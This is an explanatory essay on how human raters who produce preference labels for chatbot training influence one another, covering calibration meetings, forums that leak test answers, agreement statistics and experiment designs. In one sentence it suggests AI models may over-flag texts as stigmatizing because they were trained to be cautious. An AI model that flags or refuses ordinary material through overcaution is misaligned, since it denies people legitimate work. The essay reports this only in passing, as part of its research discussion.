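This shift did not appear in the average size of the examiners' errors. The three groups did not differ significantly in how far their marks were from the principal examiner's, regardless of direction. An examiner who gives one script two marks too many and the next script two too few has the same average distance as one who gives both scripts two too few, but only the first examiner's errors cancel out.

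### Do meetings make examiners more accurate?

Exam boards hold meetings much like calibration meetings to standardize marking. In *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking?*, Raikes, Fidler and Gill (2010) tested these meetings with 12 experienced and 12 new psychology examiners. Everyone marked a batch of answers, went through training, and then marked a similar batch. During training, they marked sample answers, compared their marks with a team leader's marks and written explanations, and talked to the leader by phone. A random half of each group also attended a meeting where the leaders discussed the samples and explained the correct marks.

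The researchers measured accuracy by how close each examiner's marks were to a team leader's. By this measure, almost all the examiners improved, with or without the meeting. The meeting's additional effect was small, sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

| Type of question | Questions covered in training | Similar questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Two-mark | The meeting helped slightly | The meeting made no clear overall difference |
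| Four-mark | Accuracy fell, especially for new examiners who met | The meeting helped very slightly |
| Essay | New examiners improved more without the meeting | Examiners improved more without the meeting |

Examiners also improved on questions that the training hadn't covered, which suggests they had learned something general. But every examiner received some training, so practice could account for part of the improvement.

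On the four-mark question, the training moved examiners' marks away from those of the leader who had trained them. Raikes and colleagues call this an unintended consequence but don't explain it. Like Ines, the examiners may have inferred the wrong rule from the sample answers, since they had worked through only 20 for that question.

The experiment can't show whether the leaders were right. *Which is better*, an article on exam marking, notes that exam boards implicitly treat the principal examiner's marks as absolutely correct when they monitor marking. This is reasonable for factual answers with a detailed mark scheme, which Raikes and colleagues used, but less so when raters choose between a warm answer and a concise one.

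The leaders may have had substantial influence even though the meeting had a small effect, because the examiners who stayed at home also studied the leaders' marks. Written explanations seem to have spread the leaders' judgments about as well as a meeting did. Replacing meetings with an annotated answer key therefore may not make raters more independent.

Greatorex and colleagues compared three ways of preparing history examiners. In one group the principal examiner decided how to interpret the mark scheme, in another the examiners decided together, and a third group had no meeting. The groups' reliability did not differ significantly. The examiners nevertheless rated such meetings 6.25 out of 7 for usefulness, as high as the mark scheme. Some said meetings made them more confident, which could explain the high rating.

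These examiners had previously marked another paper from the same exam, so they may already have shared most of their standards. People who have just started comparing chatbot responses share fewer standards, so a meeting could teach them more, but they would also have less experience to draw on when questioning the lead.

### Consistency and severity

Training can make raters more consistent with themselves without making them agree with each other. In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, Cushing Weigle (1998) studied eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters of English essays at UCLA before and after training. Greatorex and colleagues cite her work as evidence that training improves individual consistency. Eckes cites it among studies in which some raters remained stricter than others after training, along with research that found such differences lasting three years.

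Severity is less of a problem in preference labels. If Ruth is stricter than Ines and gives both responses a point less, she still prefers the same one. But differences in how much raters care about a particular fault can change which response they prefer. Suppose response B would be one point better than A if it didn't contain an unsupported claim. Ruth takes off two points for the claim and picks A, while Ines takes off half a point and picks B. The studies of severity don't show whether training would bring their penalties for the claim closer together.

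In *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (2021), Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues tried to increase agreement among 42 reviewers at a Norwegian foundation by giving them feedback about scores. They randomly assigned the reviewers to two groups. One group received individual reports, before and during the next round of reviews, comparing their scores with the whole committee's. The other received one general report showing how the committee's scores were distributed.

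Reviewers scored proposals from 1 to 10. The average gap between two reviewers' scores for the same proposal fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points in the individual-feedback group and from 2.0 to 1.8 in the general-feedback group. These changes did not differ significantly, so the trial provides no good evidence that individual feedback worked better. Every reviewer received some kind of report, so the trial can't show whether the gaps narrowed because of the reports or because the reviewers gained experience.

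Reviewers learned from their individual reports whether they were stricter than average, but not which proposals they had misjudged or how to weigh the criteria. A strict reviewer could add a point to every score, which would leave her ranking of the proposals unchanged. Similarly, if an operator tells Ruth that she chooses the longer response 40 percent of the time and the team does so 60 percent of the time, she doesn't learn which of her labels are wrong. She could match the team's rate by picking the longer response in more close calls, whether or not it is better.

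### Panels that set pass marks

Professional exams often use a panel of experts to set the pass mark, the number of correct answers a candidate needs. In the Angoff method, each expert estimates the chance that a barely qualified candidate would answer each question correctly. If an expert's estimates for three questions are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, her proposed pass mark is the sum, 1.8 out of 3. The experts usually discuss and revise their estimates before their proposals are averaged. As with many preference labels, no one can look up the correct result.

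In records from 260 experts who set pass marks for 38 licensing exams, discussion drew individual ratings toward the group's average but did not push the groups toward extremes. Russell tried a similar procedure with experts who judge how well test questions match the content they should cover. Discussion raised their agreement but barely changed their overall judgments.

This convergence can make ratings look more precise than they are. For one set of medical exams, researchers calculated that keeping the error in the pass mark below 2 percent took at least ten experts before discussion but only six afterwards, because the smaller spread of ratings made each expert look more reliable. But if ten experts all move closer to their average without changing it, the pass mark stays the same and is no more accurate than before. The usual formula for precision assumes independent ratings, and ratings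 are no longer independent after discussion. Novaković, in *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings*, discusses the pressure to conform in such meetings and warnings that discussion can create reliability artificially.

Operators can also help raters become more consistent without showing them anyone else's opinion. In *Non-numeric Intrajudge Consistency Feedback in an Angoff Procedure*, a randomized experiment with 36 experts, those who received feedback on their own consistency became significantly more consistent than those who didn't. The effect was stronger after the first round than after the second. A labeling operator could ask Ruth to reconsider two of her labels that seem to contradict each other, such as one that penalizes an unsupported claim and one that ignores a similar claim. She might still settle on a bad rule, but she wouldn't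 be adopting it from another person.

### When a shared scale loses information

Teams often use meetings to agree on what a rating means, as the grant panels did when they argued about what a 4 should mean. In *The wisdom of collective grading*, Lyon and Morreau (2017) found that such agreement can make a group's decisions worse. They simulated panels that used verbal grades such as "good chance" and "unlikely" to pick the most probable events from a list. Panels whose members all interpreted the grades the same way sometimes did much worse than panels whose members interpreted them differently.

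In an invented example, three raters can tell that one response deserves 6.2 out of 10 and another 6.8, but they can record only "fair" or "good". If they have agreed that "good" starts at 7, both responses get three votes for "fair", and the labels don't show which is better. If "good" instead starts at 6 for one rater, 6.5 for another and 7 for the third, the weaker response gets one vote for "good" and the stronger gets two.

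The simulation doesn't carry over exactly to raters who compare two responses directly, since they can just pick the better one. But a shared cutoff may still lose information when a response has both a strength and a fault. Suppose response B is friendlier than A but contains an unsupported claim. If raters differ in how serious a claim they will tolerate, B's share of wins falls gradually as the claim becomes more serious, and a reward model can learn how much such claims matter. If a meeting gives everyone the same cutoff, B always wins when the claim is less serious than the cutoff and always loses when it is more serious. The labels then look cleaner but contain less information about how close each comparison was.

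### A newcomer disagrees

A shared standard may go unnoticed until someone joins who hasn't learned it. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small research team that judged whether news passages and Reddit posts expressed stigma toward people with conditions such as schizophrenia. In one round, three experienced members all agreed on 62 percent of 120 texts. In the next, a doctoral student new to the task replaced a professor, and all three agreed on 39 percent of 150 texts. The student marked 67 percent of the texts as stigmatizing, while the two returning members marked 30 and 25 percent.

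Agreement between pairs shows where the drop came from. When three people answer yes or no, either all three pairs agree or exactly one pair does. If all three people agree on a share a of the texts, the pairs' agreement rates therefore add up to

3a + (1 − a) = 1 + 2a

The two returning members agreed with each other on 68 percent of the texts in the earlier round and 69 percent in the later one. The professor had agreed with one of them on 70 percent and the other on 85 percent, but the newcomer agreed with them on only 54 and 55 percent. If the newcomer had matched the professor's rates, all three would again have agreed on (0.69 + 0.70 + 0.85 − 1)/2 = 62 percent of the texts, so the newcomer's disagreements account for the whole drop in three-way agreement.

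In most of these disagreements, the newcomer saw stigma where a returning member didn't. The reverse happened on fewer than 5 percent of the texts, whereas someone who marked a random 67 percent of the texts as stigmatizing would have produced it on about 8 to 10 percent. This suggests that the newcomer had a lower threshold for stigma and wasn't just labeling carelessly.

The returning members may have shared an unwritten standard. They had worked on earlier rounds, and the team resolved its disagreements through discussion, so they could have learned to exclude certain texts without the written guide making this clear. Tests of four AI models by Baes and colleagues slightly support this explanation. With minimal instructions, all four models marked more texts as stigmatizing than the team did in its final labels. Adding a definition, examples and the team's written rules reduced the excess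 for three of them. But models may also flag too much because developers have trained them to be cautious.

Another possibility is that the newcomer had too little training. Baes and colleagues mention a training exercise only before the following round, and it covered a different question, whether a text expressed stigma or described someone's experience of it. Too little training and a private standard could both be to blame, since a newcomer would learn whatever the guide leaves out during training.

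The two rounds also used different texts. The returning members agreed with each other about as often in both rounds, so the new texts were probably not much harder for them. The new texts could still have been harder for someone who hadn't discussed similar cases.

In the later round, the team also told its members for the first time to distinguish texts that display stigma from texts that merely discuss it. Baes and colleagues told the AI models that a text that "simply describes an incident of stigma" by someone else counts as stigmatizing, but they write that, in the human labeling, such a text counted only if the passage itself displayed stigmatizing attribution, treatment or language. If the newcomer understood the rule in the broader sense, that could explain many of the additional positive labels.

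The newcomer may have been right about some of the disputed texts, since there was no outside answer to check against. *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement* notes that exam judges who disagree too often may face retraining or dismissal. Retraining or dismissing the newcomer would probably have restored agreement without showing whose threshold was better. The team would have learned more from several newcomers using the same guide. If they had agreed with each other but not with the returning members, that would have been strong evidence of a standard the team hadn't written down.

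### One reply, many raters

Some raters can also exchange standards and verdicts outside meetings. Eidelson describes a recording in which a manager encouraged employees to share memes and jokes on GlobalLogic's internal channels, though the recording doesn't show whether raters also discussed labels there.

A forum can spread an answer much faster than individual corrections can. Suppose 120 raters read a reply saying that detail outweighs an unsupported claim. Each labels 40 comparisons a day, and one comparison in 50 raises this question. The reply can then affect 120 × 40/50 = 96 labels a day, or 480 in a five-day week. The same advice given only to Ruth would affect about four labels that week. Raters can also find the reply months later, even if its author has since changed her mind.

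Forum readers may not see the comparison behind a question. If Ruth asks whether a friendly, detailed answer should beat a short one, but doesn't mention that the detailed answer recommends bleach, they could reasonably reply that "detail usually wins" without knowing that this is bad advice for her comparison. In a calibration meeting, everyone can see both responses, so someone might notice that one recommends bleach.

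A few active members can gain a lot of influence in a forum. If a question gets only one reply and everyone follows it, the effective number of raters for that rule is one. Someone who answers 40 percent of the questions sets 40 percent of the forum's rules. If she likes long answers, many of those rules may favor length. She may post often because she knows the guidelines well, or because she has more free time or enjoys giving advice. Readers who often see her name may assume she speaks for the operator.

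Forums connect some workforces more than others. In 2016, Ming Yin and colleagues published a map of communication among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. More than 10,000 workers reported which other workers they communicated with. Most had no reported connections, but the rest formed a substantial network, largely through online forums. Contractors' employees who share a company chat may be more connected. This kind of map can underestimate influence, because someone who reads a forum without talking to anyone appears on it as isolated.

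### How test answers leak

Answers shared on forums can undermine the tests that operators use to check raters. Suppose a rater agrees with the answer key 70 percent of the time and needs 16 correct answers out of 20 to qualify. Her chance of passing is 24 percent. If she learns five of the answers from a forum, she needs only 11 of the remaining 15, and her chance rises to 52 percent, even though her labels on other comparisons are no more accurate.

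Raters can leak the answers to test items without meaning to cheat. Operators often hide these items among ordinary comparisons, so a rater who asks for help with a puzzling comparison may not know that it is a test. If several people remember the reply, they will all give the same answer when they reach the item. The operator could take their agreement as evidence that the raters are skilled and the guidelines are clear.

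A leaked answer also comes without a reason, so raters may infer a bad rule from it and apply that rule to comparisons outside the test.

Psychologists also worry about leaks, because people who have taken part in a study may tell future participants about it. John Edlund and colleagues measured this in 2009 with a guessing task whose answer participants learned only at the end. Only a small share of later participants already knew the answer, presumably because someone had told them, and asking participants to keep the details secret reduced that share. Raters have stronger reasons to share answers, since they can lose their work if they fail a test, and a forum lets one person tell everyone at once.

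Operators can limit the damage by replacing test items regularly and comparing raters' scores on old and new ones. If scores are much higher on items that have been in use for months, raters may have learned the answers from each other.

### Why raters need somewhere to ask

Closing the forum would remove a useful source of information about the task. According to Android Authority, raters worried in internal chats about a Google rule that told them to rate the parts of a prompt they understood and add a note about their lack of expertise. A rater could reasonably wonder how to choose when the better answer depends on the part she doesn't understand. If a dozen raters ask about this on the forum in a week, the operator can see that the instruction is unclear, but if they all guess in private, the operator sees only inconsistent labels and may blame the raters.

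Contact with colleagues also matters to people who work alone. In the survey by Greatorex and colleagues, an examiner from the group without a meeting complained of having "no sense of being part of a team", and another said meetings keep examiners from becoming isolated. Raters who work from home may value a forum for the same reason, even if it doesn't improve their labels.

An operator can keep these benefits by answering questions with a standard and the reason for it, then adding both to the written guidelines. Staff can answer questions about a particular comparison privately, so that the verdict doesn't circulate without its context. An official answer can also be wrong, and raters are more likely to follow it than a colleague's opinion. The operator should therefore record when it gave each answer, so that it can recheck the labels raters gave afterwards if the answer was wrong.

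## How can a labeling team tell herding from learning?

Suppose Ines picks the answer that recommends bleach for the wool rug, talks to Ruth, and switches to the safe one. Ines learned something about the comparison if Ruth showed her a care label, but she herded if she gave in because Ruth sounded sure. The final label and the rise in agreement are the same either way.

Agreement with a reviewer doesn't distinguish herding from learning either. Resnick and colleagues give an example for automatic classifiers that also applies to raters. Suppose a reviewer is right about 90 percent of comparisons. A rater who is always right agrees with her 90 percent of the time. A rater who copies all her mistakes and adds an equal number of his own also agrees with her 90 percent of the time, but he is right only 80 percent of the time.

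### What discussion does to agreement statistics

Statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa subtract the agreement that would occur by chance. They rely on the assumption that each rater decides independently, in which case any remaining agreement must come from something the raters noticed in the items. After a discussion, that agreement can also come from the raters' influence on each other.

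If two raters both record the result of the same coin toss for each comparison, each picks response A about half the time. Raters choosing independently at that rate would agree on 50 percent of comparisons, but these two agree on 100 percent. Kappa is therefore (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1, the highest possible score, even though the labels contain no information about the responses.

Beher and colleagues avoided these statistics because their group discussions violated the assumption of independence. They reported the plain percentage of agreement instead, but the coin-tossers would get a perfect score on that too. A team can still calculate alpha from first-pass labels, which are more likely to be independent. For final labels, alpha mostly shows how many disputes the raters settled.

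Four tests provide better evidence.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare first-pass labels with final ones | How many labels changed, and who moved toward whom | Whether the changes were improvements |
| Have separate groups discuss the same comparisons | Whether discussion leads different people to the same answer | Whether that answer is right |
| Include comparisons with checkable answers | Whether the changes made labels more accurate | What happens on questions of taste |
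| Assign raters to reviewers at random | Whether reviewers change raters' later first-pass labels | Which reviewer is right |

### Keeping first-pass labels

Saving each rater's first choice requires no extra labels, but some raters would have changed their minds without talking to anyone. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten raters judge the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. When raters had first found one response only slightly better, their choices were so inconsistent that the researchers didn't use those comparisons to test their models.

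These changes can look like persuasion. When two raters disagree about two options, they will agree if exactly one of them switches. Suppose each rater has a 15 percent chance of choosing differently when asked again. Two raters who disagreed will then agree 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5 percent of the time, even if they never spoke. To measure the actual rate, the team can return some disputed comparisons to both raters without mentioning the dispute and see how often they agree the second time.

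### Separate groups

In Pier and colleagues' mock grant panels, discussion raised agreement within panels but not between them. A labeling team can run the same comparison if its groups share no reviewer, meeting or forum. Otherwise, one forum reply could reach every group and make them agree.

If the groups agree more after discussion, they may have found the same evidence or share a mistaken belief. In *Working in Pairs*, Ho and Yin (2018) asked online workers whether the dogs in photographs were Siberian huskies or malamutes. When people worked alone, the majority was wrong on about 20 percent of the photographs, so separate groups could easily have agreed on the wrong breed.

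### Comparisons with checkable answers

The team can plant comparisons in which one response contains an error that anyone can look up, then count how many raters switch to the right answer and how many switch away from it. Even if most switches are to the right answer, that doesn't prove raters are learning. Suppose three raters are each independently right 70 percent of the time, and whoever is outvoted always gives in without hearing a reason. The lone rater is wrong in 44.1 percent of comparisons and right in 18.9 percent, so 70 percent of switches are to the right answer. Conformity alone raises each rater's accuracy from 70 to 78.4 percent.

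Comparisons where the lone rater starts out right are the most informative. If raters only conform, she never wins. If they weigh evidence, she should win some of the time, and more often than a lone rater who is wrong.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) counted switches from wrong answers to correct ones and from correct answers to wrong ones. People and AI models judged which of two statements about science or technology was true, before and after reading a debate between two AI models. Some judges also deliberated in panels. In panels of similar judges, apparently made up of AI models, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, even though the judges with correct answers had been more confident. In diverse panels, those in the minority gave up wrong answers more often.

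Easy checks can miss influence on harder questions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 annotators tagged quotations from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Those who saw tags suggested by an AI model often adopted them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels, and they felt more confident. But the share who failed questions testing their understanding did not change significantly. The researchers had chosen questions on which nearly all earlier annotators agreed, so a team that watched only those questions would have missed the influence. Comparisons with checkable answers should be about as hard as the ordinary ones.

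A team can also separate the effect of a colleague's verdict from that of her evidence by showing some raters only the verdict and others only the evidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison among people who checked facts in AI-written text. Those who saw an AI model's label, explanation and confidence relied on it too much, while those who saw only search results and evidence trusted the assistance more appropriately. If Ruth's verdict alone changes as many ratings as a care label does, raters are probably following Ruth.

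### The reflection problem

Teams that work together often label alike, but this doesn't show that their members influence each other. A group's average reflects its members' behavior whether or not it also affects them, which makes influence hard to test for. The economist Charles Manski called this difficulty the reflection problem.

Raters on a team may agree for at least three reasons:

- They influence each other.
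- They were similar to begin with, perhaps because the team lead hired people who share her taste.
- They saw the same items or worked under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who suspect that stress affects raters' choices, note that preference data often includes timestamps, which could show whether raters who agreed were working at the same time.

A simplified version of the model in Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, shows how influence and similarity can produce the same data. Let y be the number of percentage points above 50 at which a rater chooses the longer response. Suppose it depends on her own inclination z and on her team's average ȳ:

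y = z + βȳ

Here β is the strength of the team's influence. Averaging over the team gives ȳ = z̄ + βȳ, so

ȳ = z̄/(1 − β)

If a team chooses the longer response 61 percent of the time, ȳ is 11. The raters may favor longer responses by 11 points on their own and have no influence on each other (β = 0). Or they may favor them by only 5.5 points on their own, and influence doubles that (β = 0.5). The team's average is the same in both cases, so the operator needs other information about the raters' own inclinations, such as labels from before they joined the team.

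Manski also showed that researchers can't infer who belongs to whose group from behavior alone. This is a problem for forums, where the operator may not know who read a reply. Manski thought economists and sociologists could hold opposite views about social influence for so long because the available data couldn't readily settle the question.

In *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems* (2017), Baird, Meadows and colleagues analyzed the accuracy of 567 examiners in 110 teams, each led by a supervisor who ran its training discussion. For each exam paper, every examiner marked the same five scripts, which the principal examiner had also marked. The examiner's team accounted for 16 percent of the unexplained variation in accuracy, and the individual examiner for only 6 percent. Baird and colleagues concluded that supervisors had created different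 marking cultures during training. That is plausible, but they don't report that examiners were assigned to teams at random, so the teams may have differed before training.

On other scripts, the supervisors themselves decided the correct mark after seeing the examiner's, and the variance between teams was less than half as large (0.103 instead of 0.224). An operator who scores raters only against their own reviewer could likewise miss much of the difference between teams.

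### Assigning raters to reviewers at random

Assigning raters to teams at random removes the link between a rater's traits and those of her teammates. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) describes how economists have used random assignment to study peer influence among college roommates and military cadets.

Suppose an operator randomly assigns ten raters to reviewer A and ten to reviewer B. Before their first review, all 20 label the same 100 comparisons, and both teams choose the longer response 52 percent of the time. After a month, they label those comparisons again without seeing anyone else's judgments. A's raters now choose the longer response 61 percent of the time and B's raters 50 percent.

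Raters were assigned at random, so newcomers were equally likely to join either team. If A had picked her own raters, she might have picked newcomers, and their still-changing standards could have caused the 11-point gap even though the teams started at equal rates. If the teams also had the same instructions, pay and kinds of work, the gap must come from the reviewers, from chance, or from something else that happened within one team.

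The operator must include raters who leave in the test. If A dismisses raters who prefer short responses, her team's rate rises even if no rater changes their mind. The operator can avoid this by testing everyone before any dismissals, or by also testing those who left.

### Why two reviewers are not enough

If all the labels were independent, the standard error of the 11-point gap would be

√(0.61 × 0.39/1,000 + 0.50 × 0.50/1,000) = 2.2 points

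The gap is five times the standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation if the labels were independent. But raters on a team may talk to each other, and one persuasive member could move everyone. If this gives labels within a team a correlation of just 0.01, 1,000 labels are worth about 91 independent ones, according to the formula for the effective number of raters. The standard error then rises to 7.3 points, and the gap is only one and a half times that.

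The operator therefore needs a standard error clustered by reviewer, which accounts for correlation among labels under the same reviewer. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) similarly clusters its standard errors by discussion group. With only two reviewers, the operator can't estimate how much teams would differ for other reasons, because the only difference between teams she can observe is the one she is trying to explain.

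Suppose the operator instead has six reviewers, each of whom first labels the 100 comparisons blind. All six teams start at 52 percent.

| Reviewer | Reviewer's own rate of choosing the longer response | Her raters' rate after a month |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 61% |
| B | 45% | 50% |
| C | 65% | 55% |
| D | 60% | 57% |
| E | 50% | 51% |
| F | 40% | 50% |

The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.35, which means that if one reviewer's rate is 10 points higher than another's, her raters' rate is on average 3.5 points higher. Treating each team as one observation gives a standard error of 0.07 and a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.55, which is good evidence that raters drift toward their own reviewer. With A and B alone, the slope would be 11/25 = 0.44, but we couldn't estimate its error because a line always fits two points perfectly.

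### What the gap does not reveal

Random assignment shows that having a particular reviewer made a difference, but not how. *Estimation and Inference for Peer Effects under Conditional Random Assignment* (2026) explains that random assignment alone doesn't separate the effect of other people's behavior from the effect of their traits. A's raters may have copied her taste for long answers, or she may reject so many labels that they hurry and choose the longer response because it looks more thorough. The operator can also tell a random half of the raters that no reviewer will see their test labels. If those raters choose the longer response less often than the rest of their team, some of A's apparent influence was compliance.

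The gap also doesn't show which reviewer is right. A's raters may have improved if the longer response is better in 60 of the 100 comparisons, but B's may be more accurate if it is better in 50. Even a matching rate doesn't show that a team is accurate, because the team could choose the longer response in exactly the 50 comparisons where the shorter one is better. The operator can use checkable answers to settle matters of fact, but for matters of taste it would need independent choices from people like the chatbot's users.

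### What experiments exist

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied contact between people who produce preference labels. The closest experiments either changed something else about preference labeling or varied contact in a different kind of task.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare two short routes taken by a vehicle in a simple game. One route might earn more points while the other showed better decisions. The researchers showed some people calculations of one of these qualities, trained others to judge by it, and changed only the wording of the question for a third group. Each method significantly changed people's choices in at least some cases. A trainer can therefore change the standard behind preference labels, but the experiment doesn't show whether raters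 pass standards on to each other.

Ho and Yin did vary contact between workers, by randomly assigning pairs to start with either two tasks they discussed or tasks they did alone. In discussion tasks, each worker answered independently, then saw the partner's answer and chatted for up to two minutes before submitting a final answer. The workers labeled dogs, copied license plates from photographs or transcribed speech, and earned a bonus for each correct answer.

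Discussion significantly reduced errors in all three kinds of task. On the dog photographs, the majority's error rate fell from about 20 percent to about 10. Workers who expected a discussion also spent longer on their first answers about the dogs, 21 seconds compared with 16, but those answers were not significantly more accurate. The improvement looks like learning, because most of it came from the conversations, in which workers pointed out details that their partners had missed.

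The improvement didn't carry over to the next tasks, which workers did alone. In another experiment, workers judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Their later solo answers improved only if an expert had explained the correct answer after the discussion and the new meals involved the same principle. Workers who received the expert's explanation without discussion had an error rate of 22.7 percent, compared with 27.3 percent for those who had both, a difference that could be due to chance.

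These results suggest that a brief chat between equals can correct the answer to one item without changing anyone's general standard. A reviewer who corrects the same raters for months, and can reject their work, may have a more lasting effect. Ho and Yin measured only the accuracy of later answers, so they would not have noticed partners' mistakes becoming more alike.

### The smallest useful experiment

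A labeling team could model its test on an experiment by Raczynski (2014), described in *Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment*. He randomly assigned 66 essay raters to train alone or together, then had them all score the same 50 essays, which experts had also scored.

For preference labels, an operator could randomly assign 60 raters to 12 reviewers, five to each. The raters would label the same 100 comparisons before their first review and again a month later. The reviewers would label those comparisons once, blind. That takes 60 × 100 × 2 + 12 × 100 = 13,200 extra labels.

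de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, paid people $3 for a tutorial and ten preference comparisons. At 30 cents a label, the experiment would cost about $4,000, though expert raters would charge much more. At the pace of Wen and colleagues' raters, about 40 comparisons a day, each rater would need five working days in total and each reviewer two and a half.

A smaller experiment would probably be inconclusive. Suppose the reviewers' own rates of choosing the longer response have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and teams differ only because of their reviewers and random variation in individual labels. With 12 reviewers, the standard error of the slope would be about 0.1, so the experiment would very probably detect an influence of 0.35. An experiment with six reviewers and teams of five would miss that influence about half the time.

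About 40 of the 100 comparisons should have checkable answers, so that the operator can tell herding from learning. If each reviewer gets four of those wrong, the experiment yields 12 × 4 × 5 = 240 later labels on comparisons that a rater's own reviewer misjudged. The operator can compare these with other teams' labels on the same comparisons. If raters move toward their reviewer when she is right but not when she is wrong, they are probably learning to judge the evidence. If they follow her equally either way, they are probably learning only what she likes.
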